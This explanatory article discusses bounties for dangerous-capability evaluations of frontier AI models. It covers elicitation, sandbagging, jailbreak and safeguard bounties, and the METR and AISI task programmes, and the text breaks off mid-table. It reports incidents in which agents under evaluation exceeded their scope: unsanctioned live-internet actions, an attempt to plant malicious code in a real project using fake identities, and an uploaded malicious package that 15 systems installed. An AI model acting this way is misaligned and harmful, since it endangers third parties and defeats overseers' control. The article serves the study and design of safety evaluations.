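# Bounties for dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models

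## What the bounties pay for and where the idea came from

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Their developers and some government institutes test them for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or self-replicating. A bounty is a reward that people outside the testing organisation can earn by contributing to this work. Organisations have paid outsiders to build new tests and to defeat the protections around a model. Paying people who show that a model can do something dangerous that its testers missed is still a proposal. The idea for all these payments comes from the bug bounty, a reward that software companies offer to outsiders who report security flaws.

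### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

An evaluation, or eval, is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It consists of tasks, conditions (which tools the model gets and how long it may work) and a scoring rule. The evaluator may also set a threshold in advance, a level of performance at which the capability counts as dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, defines "severe" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

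One such task is The Last Ones, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The model must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database in a simulated corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and requires the model to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the original set-up gave the model a kit of security-testing tools and budgets of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack in AISI's tests. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

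A completed attack shows that the model can carry out that attack in that simulation, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the fault may lie with the test. Evaluators therefore try to get the model to show the most it can do, which they call elicitation. They improve the prompts, allow repeated attempts and build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and error handling so that it can act over many steps. If they do too little of this, the score comes out too low. The token budget can also affect the score. The technology news site The Decoder reported that on The Last Ones, the newest models keep progressing steeply past one million tokens, while older ones such as GPT-4o level off early. An evaluator who stopped at one million tokens would have underrated the newest models.

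The scaffold matters too. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on the same general-assistant questions, which require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7, at the harder of two levels, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. One of the scaffolds also had a different set of tools, which makes the comparison less exact. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models, but the results contradicted this. The questions did not involve dangerous tasks, where the size of the effect could be quite different, but there is no obvious reason it would disappear.

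OpenAI's policy accounts for this uncertainty. In a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes matching the effort that a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible and that there is no clear point at which to stop. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the capabilities it is still learning to evaluate.

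An evaluator with a deadline has to stop testing at some point, and outsiders with other techniques could continue. They don't need a high success rate, because one sound demonstration is enough to show that an earlier estimate was too low. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes average performance, which takes a large sample to measure, from the limit of what a model can do, which depends on its best case.

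### Capability and safeguard

A safeguard is training, filtering or monitoring that a developer uses to stop a model from giving harmful help it is able to give. A broken safeguard is easy to confuse with a dangerous capability, and a bounty whose designers confuse the two will pay for the wrong evidence.

In an invented example based on the network attack, a company's public model refuses to attack anything. Somebody gets round the refusals, but the model goes wrong after three of the 32 steps and never recovers. The safeguard has failed, but nobody has shown that the model can run a network attack. A second company's model refuses just as firmly, and no outsider has ever got past the refusals. When the company's engineers run a version without them, it reaches the database in three runs out of ten, which shows that the model has the capability even though its safeguard is intact.

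Evaluators try to prevent safeguards from affecting their measurements of a model's abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends testing models without safeguards that suppress their abilities. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, even if that means making a separate variant. A member of the public with an ordinary account doesn't have access to such a version. If their attempt fails, the model may be too weak, their elicitation may be poor, or the model may have refused before showing what it could do.

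### How a software bug bounty works

A software company opens a bug bounty by publishing its scope: which products people may test and which kinds of flaw count. A hunter (someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a bounty) finds one within that scope and writes it up so that others can reproduce it. The hunter then reports it privately to the company or to a platform, such as HackerOne, that handles submissions for the company. Staff check that the flaw is real and that nobody has reported it before, and they assess how much damage it could do. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) notes that the payment typically depends on scale and severity.

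Bounties generally pay nothing for a flaw that someone else has already reported. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reproduces a scheme from the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that works on harms from AI, which compares this rule with the terms of a security contractor. The contractor collects a fee whether or not anything turns up, while a bounty hunter who searches for a month and finds nothing new has worked for free.

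Once the company has the report, it fixes the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the hunter reports privately first and publishes later on agreed terms, though some programmes forbid publication altogether. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) recall in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that software vendors and outside researchers began as antagonists. Bounties and disclosure rules gave researchers money and a legal way to report flaws, and gave vendors time to fix them before they became public.

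This procedure fits AI imperfectly. A company can often fix a software flaw with a small change to the code. If a hunter shows that a model can plan a network attack, there may be no similar fix. The developer can add safeguards, retrain the model or restrict who uses it, but these measures take longer and may not remove the ability.

### Three things to pay for

The network attack also shows how the AI bounties differ. A *task bounty* would go to whoever builds the simulated network, including its steps and scoring, giving evaluators a test they lacked. An *evals-based bounty*, which Levermore proposed in 2023, would go to someone who gets a model past the threshold after it had stalled halfway in the evaluator's own runs. A *safeguard bounty* would go to someone who gets a protected model to help with the attack when it should refuse. Some safeguard bounties ask for a universal jailbreak,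 a single input or method that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions.

These bounties buy different kinds of evidence. A new task provides no information about a model until someone runs it, but evaluators can then reuse it on many models. A jailbreak is evidence about a model's protections, and its importance depends on what the model can do without them. Only the evals-based bounty pays directly for proof that an earlier capability result was too low. It also requires the most preparation, because someone must first write a test and choose a meaningful threshold.

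### From software flaws to biased models

The idea of extending bug bounties to AI was in print by February 2018. In an appendix of questions for further research, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) asked whether existing bounties would come to cover AI and whether AI vendors should pay for exploits specific to the technology. It also asked whether a government, charity or philanthropist could pay where a vendor was unwilling or unable to, for instance with popular open-source software. The weaknesses in question were ways to make a system malfunction, such as altering an image so that a classifier mislabels it or tampering with training data. The appendix did not propose a reward for showing that a properly working system could do something dangerous.

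Two years later, many of the same people turned the questions into a recommendation. Brundage and colleagues, a group of 59 that included several OpenAI staff, urged AI developers to pilot "bias and safety bounties". They argued that people with no ties to a developer had little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them. Journalists and civil society groups had done much of the work of exposing bias in deployed systems. For safety, the group suggested that bounty hunters could examine claims that a system explores its surroundings safely or copes with data unlike its training data. They thought a bounty might be worth paying even when nobody knew how to fix the problem, because users benefit from accurate documentation of a system's limits.

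They were cautious about how much this would achieve. Some properties might stay hidden despite a reward, and there might be too few hunters to give strong assurance. They also warned that a poorly specified bounty could draw people into work of little value and damage the supply of talent. They listed questions to settle first, including how much to pay, how to judge submissions and when to disclose findings. They could point to the many millions of dollars that companies had paid out in computer security as evidence that bounties work, but no company had yet tried the idea on an AI system's biases.

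Twitter ran a bounty for algorithmic bias in the summer of 2021. Kayser-Bril recounts in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that, the previous September, a user had shown that the site's image-cropping algorithm systematically cut Barack Obama out of a picture of him and a white politician. Twitter studied the algorithm, confirmed that it did not treat people equally and began to phase it out. Then Twitter (2021) shared the model and its code and invited anyone with a HackerOne account to find harms that its own study had missed. Entrants had a week. Four judges scored the entries, and the five prizes totaled $7,000, including $3,500 for first place.

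Twitter later described the scoring rubric as the hardest part to get right. Its *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* explains that the rubric had to be concrete enough to compare entries and still leave room for harms that nobody had thought to list. The judges gave points for the type of harm, then raised the score for factors such as severity, the number of people affected and the strength of the demonstration. Kucenko and colleagues report that the Algorithmic Justice League objected to the extra credit for the number of people affected, because it gives entrants a reason to ignore harms to small groups, such as trans people. The League also regretted that Twitter never published the winners' scores, which left outsiders unable to see how the rubric worked in practice.

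The entries went beyond Twitter's own findings. The winner showed that the algorithm favoured faces that were slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned. The runner-up found that it rarely picked out people with white hair in a group, and another entrant found that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Several entrants reported similar harms, so some of the effort was duplicated. Twitter was pleased with the breadth of the results, but it was judging its own contest and did not compare them with what a hired auditor would have produced for the same money.

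The conditions were also unusually easy. Entrants could experiment on the model itself, Twitter was already abandoning the algorithm, and publishing a finding about cropped photographs gives attackers little help. A company that invited the public to look for biological-weapons ability in its best model would have none of these advantages.

Early bounties for language models were small. OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Feedback Contest soon after it launched the chatbot in 2022. In 2024 the US Department of Defense ran a bias bounty on an open-source language model for members of the public based in the United States. Three winners and the entrants who passed a qualifying stage were to share $24,000. When Kucenko and colleagues searched for AI bias bounties late that year, they found five, all time-limited contests run by American organisations. Participants looked for unfair treatment of people, and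 none of the contests offered money for eliciting a dangerous ability that a model's evaluators had missed.

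## Prizes for showing a capability that evaluators missed

Patrick Levermore proposed such a reward in a report he wrote for the think tank Rethink Priorities between January and June 2023. He interviewed AI company staff, evaluators and HackerOne's chief technology officer about ways to pay outsiders to test AI models. He favoured the evals-based bounty, run by an independent organisation. He recommended a trial but was not confident that bounties would keep doing more good than harm as models became more capable.

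### How the evals-based bounty would work

An evaluator such as ARC Evals (now METR) would run the bounty, perhaps with help from a bug bounty platform. It would first decide which models are eligible. Levermore suggests either only the models that ARC Evals has audited or any existing model. Restricting eligibility lets the organiser aim large prizes at particular models, while allowing any model gives more people a reason to take part.

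A researcher would then spend about a month deciding which thresholds the organiser can publish and how to word them. The best targets are abilities that the evaluator would consider dangerous but has not yet found. Below these, the evaluator could set what Levermore calls "nearly-valuable" criteria. Somebody who meets one has shown some talent for the work but has not revealed a new danger. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at ARC Evals, told Levermore that his team knew of abilities in existing models that were difficult to demonstrate. These would suit the lower tiers, because the evaluator already knows that a bounty hunter can succeed.

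Members of the public would try to cross the thresholds using access that any customer can buy. The bounty would open after a model's release and have no fixed end date. Ideally the developer would agree to a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. Without one, the developer might close a researcher's account for trying to make its model do something dangerous. The organiser would publish every submission it considered safe to publish, because Levermore worried that the public would not see striking warnings if they were reported privately.

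The prizes would run from $1,000 to $1 million. Levermore based the top figure on a rough estimate. He started with an earlier suggestion of $10 million for a pilot prize in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He divided that by ten because he thought revealing a hidden capability was valuable, but less so than progress on alignment. The estimate reflects what a finding might be worth to the public, not how much money would persuade a skilled person to spend six months looking for one.

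He expected to pay out $500,000 in total, all of it for lesser findings, because he expected nobody to win a top prize. That would cover 500 awards of $1,000 or 50 of $10,000. The organiser would still need a funder who could pay if someone did win a top prize, since each one is $1 million, twice the expected total.

Levermore estimated four months of staff time, with one month for the researcher and three for publicity and setting up the submission process. He listed no time for judging entries, although he did for one of the alternatives. With a million dollars at stake, checking that a claimed capability is real could easily take longer than writing the criteria.

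### Why Levermore ranked it first

One alternative was a contest in which an AI laboratory would invite the public to make its model do things the laboratory had trained it not to do, and a panel would pick the winners using broad criteria. This is closer to a safeguard bounty than to a search for missed capabilities. Levermore's example was OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which attracted 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher felt that none of the entries had given OpenAI's researchers a valuable new insight, though some added examples of problems they already knew about. The researcher mostly blamed the contest's design and suggested that future entrants submit several examples of the same fault.

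In the other alternative, a third party would select about 20 trusted hunters, check their backgrounds and bring them together for a week to test a laboratory's internal models. The hunters would sign confidentiality agreements and might get access that the public lacks, such as the ability to retrain the models. Levermore expected this smaller, more skilled group to produce more novel findings, but he saw a risk that someone would leak the laboratory's secrets.

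| | Evals-based bounty | Laboratory contest | Invited hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to win | Cross a published threshold | Convince a panel | Convince judges, or meet set criteria |
| Who can enter | Anyone | Anyone | About 20 vetted people |
| Access to the model | Public | Public | Internal, with extra tools |
| Largest prize | $1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected prize money | $500,000 | $50,000 | $200,000, plus $60,000 for travel and other expenses |
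| Staff time | 4 months | 1.5 months | 4 months |

The staff estimates are loose. Levermore's separate items add up to one month for the laboratory contest and about six for the invited hunters.

Levermore ranked the evals-based bounty first mainly because precise criteria make large prizes possible. An organiser with vague or easy criteria can't safely offer a million dollars, because it might owe the money many times over. Vague criteria also put off hunters, who can't tell in advance whether a panel will reward months of work. Organisers of other AI prizes had told him that established researchers were less willing to trust and enter contests with subjective judging. He also liked that an evaluator could run the scheme without a laboratory, and that the winning examples would by definition be new to safety researchers.

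Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, suggested a variant of the laboratory contest that complicates this argument. A hunter would propose a type of problem to demonstrate. The organiser would review the method and, if it liked the idea, name a price before the hunter did the work. The hunter would then have a fairly firm promise of payment. If that promise is what attracts skilled people, an organiser could attract them this way without publishing a threshold.

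Levermore himself wrote that the criteria are difficult to define and that badly designed ones would attract few talented people and produce no persuasive examples of danger. Demanding criteria would also exclude many beginners, and a spectacular demonstration might generate excitement about AI rather than caution. Offering a bounty on a company's model without its consent could damage the organiser's relationship with that company. He therefore advised organisers to seek the company's cooperation first, and to go ahead alone only if it refused for reasons other than reasonable safety concerns.

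The evidence for the ranking was also thin. Levermore relied on interviews, the contests run by Twitter and OpenAI, and the history of software bounties. He did not compare an evals-based bounty in depth with other uses of the same money and staff, such as hiring more evaluators.

### Writing a criterion

A prize needs a more precise rule than a description of the danger. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists as one threshold element the ability to create new or sophisticated attack strategies that a skilled human attacker would recognise as effective. This is a sensible concern, but a bounty hunter and an organiser could argue for months over who counts as a skilled attacker, how new the strategy must be and whether it has to work more than once.

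For a more workable criterion, suppose that an evaluator has tested a model on a network much like AISI's The Last Ones, with nine milestones. In ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, the model never reached the protected database. Its best run ended at the fifth milestone. The evaluator publishes these results along with a practice copy of the network, and lets hunters supply any prompts and scaffold they like. The model must work without human help once a run starts, and it must succeed in at least three runs out of ten within the same token budget. The prizes, which are invented for this example, might look like this:

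| Prize | What the model must do | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Reach the fifth milestone | The hunter can reliably repeat the evaluator's best result |
| $20,000 | Reach the seventh milestone | The evaluator's own elicitation fell short |
| $200,000 | Complete the attack on the practice network | The model can carry out a whole attack on a network that the hunter has studied |
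| $1 million | Complete the attack on an unfamiliar, defended network | The ability carries over to a harder and more realistic target |

The $1,000 tier is "nearly valuable" in Levermore's sense, because it mostly identifies people worth working with. At $20,000, the evaluator is already paying for evidence that its estimate was too low. The top tier includes defenders because a success without them is weaker evidence than it appears. AISI acknowledges that its networks don't penalize models for actions that would set off security alerts, so it couldn't say whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

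Publishing a criterion helps honest hunters know what to aim for, but it also reveals what the scoring fails to check. A hunter who has studied the practice network could include the route through it in the prompts. The model would then be following a human's plan, and the evaluator would learn little about whether the model could devise its own. Testing the scaffold on an unfamiliar network makes this trick much less useful.

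A hunter can also keep running the model until it succeeds by chance. If the model has a 3% chance of completing any one run, a hunter who makes 100 runs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If the prize requires three successes in a batch of ten runs, a single batch has about a 0.3% chance of qualifying. But a hunter who runs 100 batches and submits only the best still has about a 24% chance of qualifying. The evaluator could guard against this by running one final batch itself.

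Even so, the single lucky run is worth knowing about, because an attacker who can make 100 attempts has the same 95% chance of success. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about an OpenAI bounty that requires hunters to reproduce a failure at least half the time. The post argues that a terrorist group might need only one success. An organiser could offer a smaller prize for a single success if the hunter hands over a log of every attempt and its cost.

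Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, ran into a related problem in 2025 when it paid the public for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Palisade published eight criteria, received 295 submissions and awarded nine of them prizes of $250 to $1,000. One criterion was that the misbehaviour should arise without contrived prompts. But in one winning entry, an agent had to judge whether to destroy other agents, and its prompt threatened punishment for failure. The contributor had also scripted one of the other agents to demand its release. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that contributors could keep refining their entries until they passed, which is different from finding misbehaviour that nobody provoked.

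Some refinement is desirable in a capability bounty because it is part of elicitation. The organiser needs to reward improvements that would help a real attacker and exclude those that only work on the test. Writing rules in advance to separate the two is probably the hardest part of the design.

Criteria can also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, about a month after Mythos Preview's launch, AISI reported results for a newer version of the model. That version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If a bounty had covered any model, the first customer to try a release that strong could have claimed the prize with an ordinary scaffold. The rules would therefore have to name a version, and the evaluator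 would have to test each new version before opening it to hunters.

Keeping the criteria secret would prevent some of this gaming, but it would also remove the precision that Levermore was counting on to attract talent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends that the design, scoring and difficulty of evaluations be clear and ideally open to inspection. In the network example, the evaluator could publish the scoring and the practice network but keep the final network private. This approach is harder to apply to biological weapons, because a precise list of the steps a model must get right could itself help someone build one.

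### Could the search cause the harm?

The main objection to the evals-based bounty, which Levermore took seriously, is that it pays strangers to bring out dangerous abilities. ARC Evals ran its own tests inside a virtual environment, but bounty hunters might be less careful. A hunter testing whether a model can run an email scam might send the emails to real people, and one testing self-replication on the open internet might start a process that nobody could reverse. Even a careful hunter could discover a technique that others then copy, a concern Wijk also raised.

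Levermore thought a trial with 2023 models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and he noted that an organiser could stop it at the first sign of trouble. He wanted specialist evaluators to help run any such bounty and to review its safety every year. He did not yet support running such bounties regularly on more powerful systems.

Alex Rice, then chief technology officer of HackerOne, was more relaxed. He argued that if a model can do something dangerous, well-resourced people with bad intentions will probably find out anyway, and that a bounty makes it more likely that well-meaning people find out first. He also thought it extremely rare for people to learn hacking through legitimate work and then turn to crime. Rice knew the history of software bounties well, though his company made its money from running them.

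His argument applies most strongly to governments and organised criminals, who can pay for their own search, and less to people who could never have found the technique themselves but could copy it once it leaked. Finding the technique first also helps only if somebody can act on it. Levermore suggested that a serious enough finding could justify cutting off access to the model until its developer has a fix.

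Rice's reply also doesn't cover accidents. If a hunter's test attacks a real company, it makes no difference that a criminal might have discovered the same ability a year later.

Copying professional evaluators might not keep bounty hunters from causing accidents, since AISI lost control of one of its own tests in July 2026. Its security staff noticed data leaving a research machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* traces the traffic to an evaluation of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

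In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to vouch for the code, but a human maintainer rejected it. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, described by the software developer Willison (2026), a suspicious member of the public tested the code in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly accessed. AISI found no evidence of harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

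AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising under those conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going beyond its intended scope. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

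Anthropic had similar trouble with tests that an outside partner built for it. Four of its models gained access to real organisations' systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Someone had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Another incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A bounty hunter working alone would be even less likely to notice such an incident.

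These cases don't apply directly to a public bounty, because AISI was testing configurations that ordinary customers can't buy. Anthropic reviewed three of its incidents and concluded that the filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all of them. A hunter with an ordinary account would therefore be less likely to cause this kind of accident, but the filters would also hide much of the capability that the bounty is meant to reveal. Hunters who used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could avoid the filters but would lose their protection.

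A bounty would also recreate one of the conditions that worried AISI, which thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. The top tiers of an evals-based bounty consist of tasks that the evaluator couldn't get the model to complete, and hunters would have a financial reason to make their agents as persistent as possible.

A hunter would therefore need at least the controls that AISI decided to introduce afterwards. These include tight limits on network access, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that the task can be solved within its rules. Few hunters could build all this at home, so the organiser could host the simulated network and let hunters upload their prompts and scaffolds. It could also copy in the necessary tools beforehand, so that agents did not need the open internet, and let staff stop any run.

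Palisade used part of this arrangement in its Misalignment Bounty. Contributors submitted a prompt and a packaged, isolated environment, and Palisade then ran an agent inside it. This isolates the final run, but someone looking for a missed capability might make hundreds of attempts before submitting anything, and the organiser would have to host those too.

Monitoring software can also fail. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. Its newer live monitors caught such behaviour reliably in tests. For a bounty, blocking all outside connections would be safer than relying on a monitor to detect a real target.

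The organiser would also have to protect any special access it gave out. METR (2026) reported the theft of one of its API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model, and had to alert the AI company concerned. It later tightened its rules about putting credentials on outside devices and added spending alerts where it could. If a bounty issued similar keys, many hunters would have no security staff to notice a theft. Levermore's four months of staff time would cover little of the work of providing a secure, continuously monitored testing service.

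### What organisations have tried since 2023

Nobody appears to have publicly run Levermore's full model. Palisade came closest in March 2025, when it paid outside teams to get the best performance they could from AI agents in hacking competitions. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) calls these payments "elicitation bounties".

In the first competition, AI and human teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges for a prize pool of $7,500. Palisade chose the difficulty after testing one of its own agents on older challenges, and expected AI to solve about half. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19. Petrov and Volkov see this as a sign of crowdsourcing's power, but one of the four was Palisade's own entry, an off-the-shelf coding tool with a suitable prompt. It finished one place behind the best outside team. Palisade's original test agent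 solved 14 challenges, more than the expected half, so the competition was also easier than Palisade intended.

Outsiders did better in the second competition, where the best outside team solved 20 of 62 challenges and the best of Palisade's three agents solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges required interaction with external machines, which Palisade's software wasn't designed for. The winning team had spent about 500 hours developing its own software. Even the whole $7,500 would have paid the team only $15 an hour, so the bounty mostly benefited from work that the team had other reasons to do. Palisade had invited nine security start-ups to the first event, and none accepted. The one start-up that entered had approached Palisade.

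These competitions tested whether outsiders can elicit more capability than an organiser expects. They didn't test a threshold for severe harm, and no prize depended on overturning an evaluator's published result for a particular model. Researchers have overturned such results without a bounty. Petrov and Volkov cite a set of hacking challenges on which earlier work had reported success rates of up to 40% for GPT-4o. Palisade's researchers raised this to 92% with five weeks of elicitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release testing had measured. Evaluators do miss capabilities, but it remains unclear how much more a prize would uncover.

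Other programmes have paid for related work. *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding*, by Wang, Arbeid and colleagues, describes AISI's 2024 offer to buy new evaluations and scaffolds. A good scaffold could reveal a missed capability, but AISI was paying for the tool and would do the testing itself. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers problems such as text that hijacks an agent and makes it act against its user (Help Net Security, *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, 2026). The security company Gray Swan relaunched a contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, but it rewards ways round the protections on leading models (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

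*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that criticised OpenAI's reproducibility rule, also suggests bounties for proving that a hypothetical risk is feasible. Its example is a model that replicates itself and adapts in a controlled environment. The post argues that a successful demonstration would show how the feat was possible and help others prevent it. Hunters wouldn't need to beat an evaluator's earlier result, so the bounties could cover dangers that nobody has tested for. Someone would still have to decide what counts as replication and build an environment that the model couldn't leave. The post doesn't propose a prize, a judge or a test, and its author calls the idea "very underdeveloped".

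## Payments for building new evaluations

Somebody has to build a test before anyone can offer a prize for beating it. In 2024 METR and the UK's AISI each invited the public to build tests and offered to pay for good ones. METR based its payments on how long a test would take a skilled person to solve, and AISI based its payments mainly on how long the test took to build. The formula affects which tests are worth a contributor's time, and under either one somebody still has to check that the finished test works.

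### METR's task bounty

METR wanted a large set of tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through many steps on their own. The programme's *Introduction* gives two examples of what METR hoped to learn: how many security flaws an agent can find in a network, and whether it can copy itself onto a new server. Ideally, an agent that succeeded at most of the tasks would quite likely pose a catastrophic risk, and one that made little progress on any of them would be very unlikely to. METR also wanted the difficulty to rise evenly across the set. Without tasks of medium difficulty, scores could stall for a long time and then jump, which would make it hard to predict progress from them.

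Contributors started with their own idea or one listed in METR's *Ideas*. METR's *Desiderata* calls for tasks that would take a professional at least six hours, including some longer than 20. METR wanted hard tasks first because it could easily simplify them by giving the agent hints or part of the solution. The solution also had to be new, since a model might have memorised a published one. METR's example of a poor task is writing a Python interpreter (a program that runs Python code), because models have probably trained on the source code of the existing one. An interpreter for a new and obscure language would be a better test.

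METR would not accept a task that required the agent to do anything dangerous, illegal or unethical in the real world. It preferred tasks that also looked harmless, because a refusal would not show whether the model could do the task. For example, to test whether a model can undo another model's training against helping with crime, METR suggested training the other model to avoid mathematics instead and asking the first to undo that, which takes much the same skill. METR was unlikely to accept persuasion tasks because it considered persuasion very difficult to score objectively, though relevant to many of the dangers it had in mind.

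The contributor then wrote a specification, which, according to METR's *Specification*, might cover the purpose of the task, the tools and files the agent would get, the steps to a solution, the scoring, and the time and cost for a human. METR promised feedback within a few days and advised contributors to get it before spending much time building. Approval at this stage only meant the task was ready to build.

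To implement the task, the contributor wrote code to set up the agent's environment and score its work from 0 to 1. METR suggested testing the scoring code by submitting complete, partial and wrong solutions and checking that each got the expected score. An agent also shouldn't be able to pass by luck. If a long forensic investigation ends in a yes-or-no question, an agent can skip the investigation and guess, so METR recommended hiding a random ten-character string in the evidence for the agent to find.

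Next, somebody other than the author had to attempt the task. METR's *Quality Assurance* explains that first versions often had faults, such as a missing file that made the task impossible or a loophole that let an agent cheat. The tester had to be fairly skilled in the field and work with the same resources as an agent, without inside information about the solution. They timed themselves and logged their progress every half hour or so. For programming tasks, they also saved their work at each stage so that METR could later test how an agent did when it started partway through. The author had to find the tester, and the two could split the bounty however they liked.

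METR allowed two exceptions to the full trial. If a task already had a track record, such as a homework assignment the author had completed, the author only needed to document it and check the technical set-up. If a task was too long to test in full, the tester could do an "expedited" run. The tester read the instructions, looked through the files and described how they would approach the problem, sometimes with hints or partial solutions. They then estimated how long the whole task would take.

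METR paid $300 for each hour it estimated a professional would need to complete the task, so a good ten-hour task earned about $3,000. It set the estimate at its own discretion, based on the tester's run, its own run or both. Time spent waiting for a computer didn't count. METR could pay less for repeated steps and untested parts, and it could add up to 50% for an especially good task, meaning one that was original, relevant to a threat and easy to run. It also used the bounty to find new staff, and offered to fast-track job applications from contributors whose work it liked.

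METR had paid out over $100,000 by the time it stopped taking submissions on 18 November 2024. At the basic rate, $100,000 pays for about 330 hours of task time, or 33 ten-hour tasks. METR said it would still welcome ideas for tasks and hire people on contract to build them. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason for ending submissions. One guess is that the work of checking them was part of the reason, since METR's *Documentation* describes quality assurance as the main difficulty in assessing tasks.

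METR doesn't appear to have published how many bounty tasks entered its later test suites, but at least one probably did. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) is by someone who built a task in April 2024 on terms that match the bounty's. METR included that task in HCAST, its collection of software tasks, and then in a 2025 study of how long a task AI models can complete. The study used 170 tasks from several sources, and METR's January 2026 description of the updated suite doesn't separate the bounty tasks from the rest.

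### The UK institute's two-stage programme

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was just starting its programme when METR closed its own. AISI thanked METR for its guidance and asked the public for scaffolds and for tests of autonomous abilities, such as whether a model can replicate itself across the internet.

Applicants first submitted only a design. A member of the technical staff reviewed each one, and applicants whose evaluations reached the building stage received £2,000 for computing costs. They agreed a timetable with AISI and got feedback as they worked. AISI said it would tell them as early as possible how likely they were to be paid, and offered to put people with similar ideas in touch. Finished work was due by 15 March 2025.

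Builders received the full payment only if the finished evaluation met AISI's criteria. AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, with more for exceptional work. At £100 an hour, the £3,000 to £15,000 range covers tasks that take 30 to 150 hours to build. The amount depended on how well the task met the criteria and on the development time "required", so a slow builder presumably couldn't bill for every hour worked.

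Scaffolds had their own judging criteria and terms for payment and ownership. AISI offered to buy them or to license them, and under a licence the developer would keep the software and could use it elsewhere. Unlike a test, which becomes less useful once its solution gets out, a scaffold can stay useful when many people have it. Scaffolds had to improve a model's performance at planning, carrying out tasks or coding, and had to work with Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. METR moved its test suite to Inspect in January 2026, which should make it easier for the two organisations to share tasks.

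AISI extended the deadline for designs by two weeks, to 14 December 2024, because interest was higher than expected. It doesn't appear to have published how many people it paid or how many of their tasks it used, so it's unclear whether the applicants could build good evaluations.

### What each formula rewards

In hypothetical task A, the agent must find and repair a fault in a large, unfamiliar program. The builder already has a suitable private program and needs 10 hours to plant the fault and write the scoring, while a professional needs 20 hours to complete the repair. In hypothetical task B, the agent must break into a small network with working defences. The builder needs 40 hours to build the network, but a skilled attacker needs only 2 hours to break in.

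| | Task A: repair the program | Task B: attack the network |
|---|---|---|
| Time to solve | 20 hours | 2 hours |
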